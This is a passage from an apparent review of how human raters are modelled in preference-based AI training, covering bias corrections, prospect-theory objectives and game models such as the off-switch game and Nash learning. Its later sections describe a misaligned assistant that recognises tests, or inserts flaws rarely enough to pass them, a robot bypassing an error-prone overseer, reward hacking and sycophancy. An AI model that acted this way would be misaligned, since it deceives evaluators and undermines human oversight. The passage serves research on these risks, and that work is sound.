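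Horter and colleagues avoid measuring each bias by having an AI judge look for signs of it. The judge estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the recorded choice, and the researchers set

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β changes around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the formula works almost like a switch that keeps or discards each choice.

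The researchers created the preference labels without human raters. They started from about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases written to reveal cognitive biases, paired the least biased option in each with the most biased, and labelled the biased option as the winner 75% of the time. A small language model trained on these labels with a fixed β chose the correct option only about 1.7% of the time, because training turned the 75% majority for the biased option into near-certainty. With the variable β, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

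The improvement depended on whether the AI judge could recognise the bias. The model's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on all 21 types of bias for which the judge told the two options apart more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point on the four types for which the judge was right less than 55% of the time. The method also needed some correct answers from outside the ratings, because the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores there.

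In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, the model was more accurate when β depended on the rater's choice and not just on the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β for every question likely to provoke a bias, whichever option the rater had picked, the model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When β depended on the choice, the model was right 54.6% of the time.

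In the length example, A is better by one unit, but B is longer, and A wins only 38 of 100 comparisons. The table gives the advantage of A that best fits these choices under different corrections.

| Correction | Estimated advantage of A |
|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | −0.5 |
| β = 0.5 for every choice | −1.0 |
| β = 0.5 for choices of B only | +0.3 |
| Subtract a known pull of 1.5 towards B | +1.0 |

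Halving β for every choice makes the estimate worse, because a 62% majority implies a larger difference between A and B when raters are less reliable. A real reward model can't fit every pair separately, so a low β mainly reduces the pair's influence on training. In both cases, B stays ahead. Halving β only for choices of B puts A ahead, but only because 38 raters picked A. If all 100 had picked B, B would still be ahead at any positive β, and a β of zero would make the choices uninformative.

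Lowering β can reduce the weight given to a biased choice, but it can't turn that choice into evidence for the other answer, as an explicit estimate of the bias can. If B would win 82% of comparisons against an equally good A because of the bias, then B winning only 62% is a sign that A is better.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Prospect theory gives developers a ready-made model of biased choice, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments with monetary gambles. Its value function measures an outcome z against a reference point z₀, such as what the person already has:

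v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

The median participant had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. For such a person, winning $100 is worth about 58 units and losing $100 costs about 129, so an even chance of either is a bad bet. A weighting function describes how people distort probabilities:

Ω(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, the usual estimate for gains, a 1% chance of winning counts as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%.

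*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method around the value function. The method learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as well as comparisons. The outcome z measures how much more likely training has made an answer, rather than an amount of money, and the reference point is the policy's overall drift from its starting model. The researchers replaced the original curve with a smoother S-shaped one that is easier to optimise. They left out the weighting function, arguing that people never see the full range of answers a model might give.

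KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. However, the details don't support the conclusion that KTO works because raters think as prospect theory describes.

By default, KTO gives good and bad answers equal weight, so it includes no loss aversion. When the researchers gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the human loss-aversion figure of 2.25, the model's scores fell on three of four benchmarks. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score fell from 52.6% to 30.5%.

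Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut that same score to 6.1%, so the shape did matter. But Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a statistical reason for this. The curve flattens at both ends, so examples that are extremely surprising under the policy hardly affect training, and many of those may be mislabelled. They call such methods "human-aware" by analogy with software designed around the limits of hardware, and don't claim that a simple formula captures human behaviour.

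In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) bring back the weighting function. Training on answers the current policy has just written usually works better than training on a fixed collection, and they suggest this is because fresh answers better match people's impression of what the model can do. Their method imitates this impression by limiting how much each word or part of a word can influence training, based on how far its probability has changed. It also updates the reference model regularly.

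Models trained on fresh answers had previously won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often against a strong rival as models trained on a fixed collection. With these changes, the two followed instructions equally well. This is again weak evidence about human raters. An AI reward model scored the training answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, not from the limits that represent distorted probabilities. The method also made training on mathematics more efficient, but a program checked those answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles may not apply to the output of AI models.

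To find out whether raters are loss-averse, researchers would have to fit the value function to raters' own choices and compare its predictions with those of the noisy-rational formula. A better-trained model can't show whether they are, because a training method may work well for reasons unrelated to psychology.

### How long a choice takes

Rating software can also record how long each choice takes, which helps with a problem that choices alone can't solve. A 73% majority may come from careful raters with a weak preference or careless raters with a strong one. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a noisy but steady rate v until it reaches a threshold a for one option or the other. In suitable units,

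P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)), and average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first equation is the noisy-rational formula again, with v as the strength of the preference and 2a in place of β. In this model, raters are more reliable when they wait for more evidence. A rater with v = 0.5 and a = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and so does one with v = 1 and a = 0.5. But the first takes four times as long on average, so the developer can tell that the second has the stronger preference and is less cautious.

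Horter and colleagues describe earlier work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) that adjusts β using signals such as clicks and time spent. They object that such methods estimate how difficult the situation is without accounting for which answer the rater picked.

Using response time has other problems. Raters spend much of that time reading, so they take longer to judge long answers even when their preference is clear. A fast choice may also be a guess, since the judges who decided in under 10.6 seconds did little better than chance. Response time doesn't reveal bias either, because a rater who instantly picks an answer because it is longer looks the same as one with a strong and genuine preference for it.

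### How much a rater can convey

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a communication channel with limited capacity. What a person wants first has to become a judgement, and the judgement then has to become a rating. Each step can lose information. Suppose there are M equally likely things that the person might want, the rater's feedback conveys at most C bits about which it is, and any answer that serves a different want is a failure. Then

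probability of failure ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the AI must fail at least 1 − 5/10 = 50% of the time. Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below this limit. Once the useful information runs out, further training fits the quirks of the feedback channel. Cao suggests this may help explain sycophancy.

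The conclusion holds if the AI gets only one piece of feedback about each want. Ten raters who each misread a request in their own way can together convey more than one, and the limit on the error falls. If all ten neglect the same consideration, the last nine add very little. So the difference between noise and bias matters here too, and the theory adds that complicated wants need better feedback as well as more of it. Cao hasn't measured any rater's capacity and leaves this to future work. The practical advice is for developers to put more effort into how they ask for feedback.

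### Designing the rating task like a survey

Chan and colleagues thought it would probably be easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. Survey researchers have long done something in between, changing how they ask a question so that predictable errors cancel out or become visible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, accept the argument of D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) that a rating is better understood as a survey answer than as a direct observation of a stable preference.

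Randomising the order of answers is the easiest of these remedies. Suppose that A is better by one unit and raters favour whichever answer comes first by half a unit. If A always comes second, it wins 62% of comparisons, instead of the 73% it would win without the bias. If the software shows A first half the time, A wins 82% of those comparisons and 72% overall, because randomisation turns the bias into noise. Developers can also randomise the wording of the question, but not length or flattery, which are part of the answer.

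A developer can find out which errors remain by repeating items. If the same rater sees an identical pair twice, disagreement between the two choices measures noise. If an irrelevant detail changes between the two showings, such as the wording of the request, a consistent shift across raters measures bias. Only the second test would have detected the 15-point shift between the two requests about a reactor's safety systems. Repeats cost money because each one takes the place of a new comparison, but a developer needs them only for a sample of items.

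A "no opinion" option should help when some raters have no preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A in the usual 73% of cases and the other 40% have no view. If the others choose at random, A's share falls to 64%, which does little harm. If they all pick B because it is longer, A's share falls to 44%, and the reward model learns to score B above A. With a "no opinion" option, they could abstain, and A's share would stay at 73%.

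People also use options like "no opinion" to avoid effort. In experiments within three household surveys, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that respondents who put in little effort were especially likely to choose "no opinion". Leaving the option out did not make the answers less consistent. A developer could instead ask raters how strong their preference is, or offer the option only on items that have drawn erratic choices when repeated.

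Raters may also change their answers depending on what they think the ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. The instructions therefore need to make clear whether raters should report what they like or what they think the AI ought to do.

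### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and try to make raters behave as the reward model assumes. Their participants learned the scoring rules of a grid-based delivery game, then compared short clips of it. The researchers tried to steer them towards either adding up the points in each clip or judging its decisions by regret.

Showing people the relevant number beside each clip moved their choices towards the intended model, but this is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked, with ten participants in each group. However, although participants who had learned to add up points made more predictable choices, a reward fitted to those choices produced good play less often than one fitted to the choices of people without this training. The points in a short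 clip don't always reveal the best overall strategy, so following the model faithfully can remove information that untrained judgement contains.

The training carried over only partly to a second game with different rules. People who had learned to add up points still did so. Those who had learned to calculate regret matched the regret model no better than untrained people did, and they reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect fatigue, but also note that untrained people were already fairly close to judging by regret, which left less room for improvement.

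The simplest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, although the rewards learned from those choices were somewhat better. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers wrote a question to encourage one way of judging, but it significantly shifted people towards a different one. Each group had only nine or ten people, but the unexpected result is a good reason to test a new wording before using it with a whole workforce.

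These models mostly agree when raters compare two complete answers to one prompt, so this kind of training would be most useful for judging an AI agent's unfinished work. For ordinary chat, the closest equivalent is to ask raters a narrower question, such as which answer contains fewer factual errors. Length and charm then influence the choice less, but the rating leaves out everything else the rater might care about.

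### What raters believe about the AI

Raters of unfinished work also have to guess what the AI will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it because they overestimate how well the car drives, training may produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls off.

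The researchers proved a limit on the damage in a simple setting with a finite set of situations and error-free choices. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step gives to the reward of the next. With γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 100 times the original misjudgement, because the policy may return to the same situation again and again.

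In their simulations, raters with accurate beliefs about the agent usually produced the best policies. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 when raters knew this and 3.5 when they believed it moved at random half the time. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when raters knew this and −8.5 when they believed it never did. In the one exception, raters who believed a slightly unreliable agent was perfect produced a better policy than raters who knew the truth.

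To test real people, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had seen safe driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with very high confidence, from 46 people per group.

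Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's known limitations and regularly showing them examples of what the current version does. For example, raters might watch a coding agent attempt a few large rewrites before they compare an ambitious plan with a modest one. This remedy takes little effort and, unlike most of the others, doesn't require anyone to know what the rater ought to prefer.

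### Who decides that a preference is a mistake?

Correcting a rater's choice means overruling a person who has said what they prefer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI do this risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. They add that people may not want an AI to reproduce shortcuts that exist because human time and attention are limited.

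The reply is convincing when a question has a correct answer and the rater was trying to find it. Someone who misjudges a probability has no stake in the error and presumably wants the AI to get it right. Even then, whoever judges the answer has to know what the rater was trying to do. In the Linda problem, for example, many people may be giving a sensible answer to a different question.

Correcting for rater bias is much less convincing when there is no correct answer. Suppose raters prefer a warm reply to a grieving user over a more informative one. An AI judge might decide that the warmth biased them, but the raters may believe the user needs comfort. Their choices would be the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right. The judge's decision then depends on its training and instructions, which means the developer largely determines it, although the result still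 looks like a model of human preferences.

One way to return the decision to the rater is to explain the suspected mistake and ask whether they want to change their answer. This is fairer than a silent correction, but people don't always agree with the experts. Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that many participants kept violating the independence condition of rational choice after reading an argument for it. A rater's agreement isn't conclusive either. Wu's participants accepted 91% of swapped answers as their own choices, so some raters might accept any correction a confident system proposed.

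However, leaving the ratings uncorrected can harm users, who are mostly not the people who rated the AI. When the AI confirms a user's mistaken belief, the user is misled because of someone else's bias. A developer therefore has good reason to correct for flattery on factual questions, even if the raters sincerely enjoyed it, but much less reason to correct the raters' taste in poetry.

Changing the rating task doesn't avoid the objection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction was clear in their game, where they had set the value of every outcome. Real raters often form a preference while answering, and then the wording of the question helps determine what they prefer.

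Dandekar and colleagues suggest a more workable test for the information that raters receive. Showing raters a representative sample of the AI's behaviour, failures included, is legitimate calibration, but picking examples to push the ratings in a desired direction is manipulation. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the examples with the AI's ordinary behaviour. They could check corrections to the reward model in a similar way if developers kept the original choices alongside the adjusted ones and recorded why they discounted each choice.

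## Game models that assume rational players

Corrections to a reward model treat the ratings as a fixed record, but people may rate differently once they know what their ratings are for, and the answers they rate change during training. Game models represent this by giving each player an aim and working out what each would do given what the others would do. Most assume that the players work this out perfectly. The models differ in who the players are, and some of the best-known ones for learning from human preferences have no human player.

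### A human who teaches a robot

A robot that infers what people want by watching them usually assumes that they act as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that people who want the robot to learn should act differently. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. They model the problem as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function, the human knows these probabilities, and each player sees what the other does.

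In their example, two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 inclusive. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot takes this as a sign to make 50 of each, which are worth 4.1 more than the 90 staples, and the total rises to 51.

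Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting like an expert is not always the best response to a robot that expects expert behaviour. They also prove that a single planner could compute the best pair of strategies, in which the robot only needs to track the current situation and its beliefs about the reward. The model predicts that raters will sometimes change their answers to teach the AI, as people did in Treiman's experiments.

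The human in this model has to know how the robot will interpret each action, and the robot has to know that the human is teaching. Suppose θ is 0.9, but the human makes one of each out of habit. The robot interprets this as teaching and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

The experiments compared demonstrations for 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The "human" was also a program, and it computed an approximately best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their planning result assumes someone can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". Later work made the game easier to solve. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient that might mislead the robot. A real cook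 who paused to think would send the robot the same signal by accident. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) adds cognitive models of the human to the same game.

### When a robot should accept an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies the same approach to whether a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot can take a proposed action at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure whether the action would do so, whereas the human knows.

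Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−4) = 2.3

A human who never errs allows the good action and blocks the harmful one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the human errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.9 × 3 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−4) × e = 2.7 − 3.1e

This falls below 2.3 once e exceeds 0.4/3.1, or about 13%. Above that value, a robot whose only goal is the human's benefit does better by bypassing the human.

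The direction of the errors matters too.

| Human's errors | Value of deferring | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | Defer |
| 10% of all decisions | 2.39 | Defer |
| 15% of all decisions | 2.24 | Act at once |
| Blocks 20% of good actions, catches every harmful one | 2.16 | Act at once |
| Blocks no good actions, misses 80% of harmful ones | 2.38 | Defer |

This robot leaves control with a credulous supervisor who misses most of the danger, but not with an overcautious one. Its calculation is correct, because good actions are nine times as common as harmful ones and blocking them loses a lot of value. But most people who install an off switch want it for the rare harmful action, which the overcautious supervisor would catch.

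Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action might be either good or harmful. A robot that is certain of the action's value should defer only if the human is perfectly rational. For a robot whose belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

gain from deferring = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(human overrules the robot)

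Sensitivity is how much more likely the human is to allow the action for each extra unit of its value, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. The robot gains more from deferring when it is less certain of the value and when the human's decisions track the value more closely. The paper's example of someone who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

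They represent an error-prone human with the noisy-rational formula. In the example above, deferring to this human is worth 2.56 when β = 1, so the robot defers, but only 2.16 when β = 0.5, so the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and the noisy-rational human as unrealistic and solves the game for any belief and any distribution of human irrationality.

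The robot also needs the right amount of confidence. If it thought the action was good with probability 0.99, it would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 1.3% of the time. If the true probability is still 0.9 and the human errs 5% of the time, deferring would be worth 2.55, but the overconfident robot acts at once and gets 2.3. Extreme uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't pick useful actions to propose.

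*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the human sends the robot a set of comparisons and the robot learns from them. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, whereas deferring was sometimes the best choice for robots that also tracked their uncertainty. This matters in practice because an ordinary reward model gives only a single estimate. But the humans in this model err only at random or because two options are too similar to tell apart, and both players know how large the errors tend to be. If everyone who sent comparisons shared a bias towards flattery, the robot would learn flattery as a preference and could become confident about it.

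### Policies that compete for approval

Feedback training usually fits one reward to all raters, which fails when majority preferences run in a circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, skip the reward and train on the preferences directly. They look for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

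Here P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model μ gives

P(π preferred to π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One player picks π to make this large, and the other picks π′ to make it small. Both players are policies, and human preferences enter only through the table of probabilities that determines the payoffs.

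Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 50% |

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B the highest score, because B wins most often. Without a drift penalty, training then produces B every time, although 65% of raters prefer A to B. If the data contained no comparisons of A with C, the reward model would rank A first. The Nash equilibrium does not depend on which pairs the developer sampled, provided the table is accurate. It gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and this mixture wins exactly half its comparisons against any of the three.

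Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium. They also give an algorithm for policies that are a list of probabilities, one for each answer. After T rounds, its distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves convergence for a related algorithm, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) computes an approximate equilibrium over a sample of answers to a single prompt. These results do not establish whether training a large language model gets that close to equilibrium.

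Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of this field, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, that without the penalty, no rival policy can win more than half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. They interpret such a policy as aligned.

That interpretation is only as reliable as the table. In the example of the user with a mistaken belief, raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one 62% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always agrees with the user, and the guarantee holds because no rival policy beats it more than half the time. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, a model that initially agreed in 20% of its answers would end up agreeing in 46%, and with τ = 0.02 it would agree in 99%. Nash learning does not assume that preferences fit on one scale, but it cannot detect mistaken preferences.

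Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. Their best version beat an ordinary reward-trained model in 60% of comparisons judged by another AI model. They caution that the two methods are hard to compare fairly because each relied on a different learned model.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have the players move in turn, as in economists' models of a market leader and its follower. One policy, the Leader, answers the prompt. The other, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to write one that raters would prefer. Apart from the drift penalties, the objective is

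maximise over the Leader the minimum over the Follower of P(Leader's answer preferred to Follower's)

In the example with three answers, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The Leader therefore wins 40% of comparisons if it picks A, 35% if it picks B and 25% if it picks C, so it always picks A. The Nash policy, unlike the Leader, has to randomise, which may be undesirable if users expect consistent answers.

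The Follower is also useful to an individual user who can reject an answer and ask again. Suppose the three groups of raters are equally large and the user's favourite answer is A. A policy that picks at random has a 70% chance of producing A within three tries. The Follower cycles through all three answers, so three tries always include A.

A larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model shows why the table of preferences matters here too. The Follower's answers did better than the Leader's on a benchmark where GPT-4 judges which answer is preferable, with length-corrected win rates of 44.6% and 35.0%. They did worse on a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, scoring 61.9% to the Leader's 71.7%. This training may not have caused the gap, because the model already did worse in the Follower's role beforehand, perhaps because the prompt was longer. But a developer who looked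 only at win rates would have missed it. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Nash learning, needs an accurate and representative table of preferences.

### Raters with an agenda

Raters can become players if they care about the trained model and misreport their preferences to influence it. Suppose three raters want replies of 100, 120 and 300 words, and the developer trains for the average, about 173. The third rater could raise the average to 300 by claiming to want 680 words. If the developer trained for the median instead, the target would stay at 120 however large a number the third rater named.

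Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem with k raters, each of whom has a reward function and wants the final policy to score well on it. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The researchers prove that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make the trained policy almost worthless. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about, which the method then treats as important.

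In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. The theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two outcomes, and either can be terrible for all but one rater.

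To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set each feature of its answers independently, for example changing their length without affecting their politeness. They then fit a separate reward function to each rater, take the median across raters for each feature, and choose a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. With enough raters and comparisons, the policy approaches the best one.

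Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use payments instead. Their players are groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports a reward model and its size. Without payments, a group can usually gain by pretending to dislike its least favourite answers more than it does. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt a standard scheme from auction theory, in which each group pays for the loss its report causes the others.

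Suppose one hospital values a formal style at 5 units, and two others value a casual style at 3 and 4. The casual style wins by 7 to 5. If the first hospital claims a value of 8, the formal style wins, but that hospital has to pay the 7 units of value that the others lose. Since the formal style is worth only 5 to it, it does better by reporting honestly. Sun and colleagues prove that under their scheme, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other groups report, and approximately the best if the reports contain measurement errors.

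These theorems assume that people know what they want and can see how to get it. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, even a dishonest rater is noisy-rational, picking a false reward function and then making random errors around it. A rater whose scores for the same answer vary widely has no single true report for the method to encourage. Payments add another difficulty because people can put a higher price on one option but choose another, as they did in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. A hospital's stated values may therefore not match the answers its staff would choose.

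The threat from strategic raters also depends on who they are. A contractor who never uses the product has little reason to lie, so fatigue is a more likely source of error. Companies that pay for a shared model, or activists who coordinate their thumbs-down ratings, are closer to the strategic players the theory assumes.

### An AI that adapts to its evaluation

Some models treat the AI as the strategic player. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Wang and Huang adapt an economic theory of employees who neglect whatever their boss can't measure. In their model, the AI divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the AI's behaviour.

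Suppose a coding assistant has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the evaluation rewards, and keeping the code readable, which it doesn't. The two matter equally to the developer, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the assistant spends 80 on the tests and 20 on readability, for a total of 13.4. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the total falls to 10.9.

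Wang and Huang prove that qualities the evaluation doesn't measure never get more effort than they should, and usually get less. Measured qualities can also get the wrong amount. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy as one such case, in which the evaluation gives too much weight to users' satisfaction.

They call the outcome an equilibrium, but only the AI makes a choice, and the evaluation stays fixed. Their claim that the distortion is inevitable goes further than their proof. One of their axioms allows any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work, but the proof assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. A single overall grade that gave tests and readability their proper weights would satisfy the axiom and cause no distortion. The result therefore applies to a rater who checks two or three cues and ignores the rest, and much less to one who weighs everything.

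Their argument about AI agents is more worrying because an agent's work has so many parts. They assume that each tool needs checking, and so does some fraction of all pairs of tools. If half the pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 33 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 2,575. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool would cover about 60% of them with 10 tools and 8% with 100.

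*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a company and an AI coding assistant that may be misaligned. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks only if the tests reveal no deliberate security flaws. Before testing, the company believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1% of tasks at random, it would pass every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result would be excellent evidence of safety.

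Passing the tests provides no evidence of alignment if a misaligned assistant can recognise a test, because it would then behave well in all 1,000 and the probability of misalignment would stay at 50%.

An assistant that can't recognise a test has to behave the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose it wants to insert as many flaws as possible after release. Its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws after release. After a clean result, the company should still put the probability of misalignment at 27%. These figures assume that the testers notice every flaw. If they notice only half, the assistant can insert flaws twice as often with the same chance of passing, which means about 20 flaws after release if it passes.

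### Why assume rational players?

These models have real advantages despite the behavioural evidence against them. Some of their guarantees cover cases that nobody thought to include in an experiment. The Nash policy does at least as well as every possible rival, and under a strategyproof method no possible lie benefits the person who tells it.

The models also force people to state their assumptions. In the off-switch game, for example, anyone who relies on people to supervise the AI has to specify how often those people make mistakes. Similarly, Kovařík and colleagues write out the argument that a clean test result proves safety, which makes it obvious that the argument holds only if the AI doesn't adapt to being tested.

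An AI can also act as if it were strategic without reasoning at all. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object, because that was enough to convince its human judges. Training repeatedly selects whatever scores well, so assuming a rational player may be a good way to predict where training leads. A more capable model may actually reason strategically, as the reward-seeking experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest.

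This defence works much better for the AI than for the human judge. A company that assumes a strategic AI is being cautious, because if the AI turns out to be less cunning, the company has probably tested more than it needed to. But it is optimistic to assume a rational judge, because the AI's incentives get worse when the judge makes mistakes.

### What each theorem requires

These results rely mainly on three assumptions: players have correct beliefs, they choose the best response to those beliefs, and their strategies are in equilibrium with one another. Of the theorems here, only those about the best joint strategies in the cooperative game need all three in full.

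| Result | Correct beliefs | Best responses | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robot achieve the best joint result | About the possible rewards and each other's strategies | Both players | Yes, and both must pick the same one |
| A robot gains by deferring | The robot's, about the action and the human | Both players | Follows from the other two |
| No rival beats the Nash policy | None, but the table must be accurate | Not needed from the rival | Yes, for the trained policy |
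| The Leader's minimum win rate | None, but the table must be accurate | Not needed from the Follower | Only the Leader's half |
| Honesty is a rater's best strategy | About the rater's own preferences only | Raters | No |
| The AI neglects unmeasured qualities | None | The AI | No, the evaluation is fixed |
| A misaligned AI passes the tests | The AI's, about the tests | The AI | No, the release rule is fixed |

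The cooperative game is the most fragile because both players need the same understanding of what each action means, and a rater and a language model can't agree on one beforehand. The off-switch result can hold despite some human error if the robot estimates that error correctly. If the robot overrates the human, it defers too much, and if it underrates the human, it takes control when it shouldn't.

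The main attraction of strategyproof methods is that they require much less of raters, who don't have to predict what anyone else will do. Raters only have to know their own preferences and recognise that reporting them honestly is in their interest, and a developer could simply tell them that honesty is in their interest. The evidence on constructed preferences mainly casts doubt on whether raters know their own preferences.

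Nash and Stackelberg learning require nothing from the human during the game, because the payoff table already includes every human error. Their guarantees would hold even if the rival policy played badly. But the trained policy has to be at or near the equilibrium, which it must reach through many small updates because neither policy computes the solution in advance.

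## When players learn instead of reasoning

For players that improve by small updates instead of working out an equilibrium, game theorists have borrowed models from biology. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith studied which animal behaviours persist when successful animals leave more offspring, and in 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote the idea down as an equation, the replicator dynamics:

rate of change of x = x × (f − average payoff)

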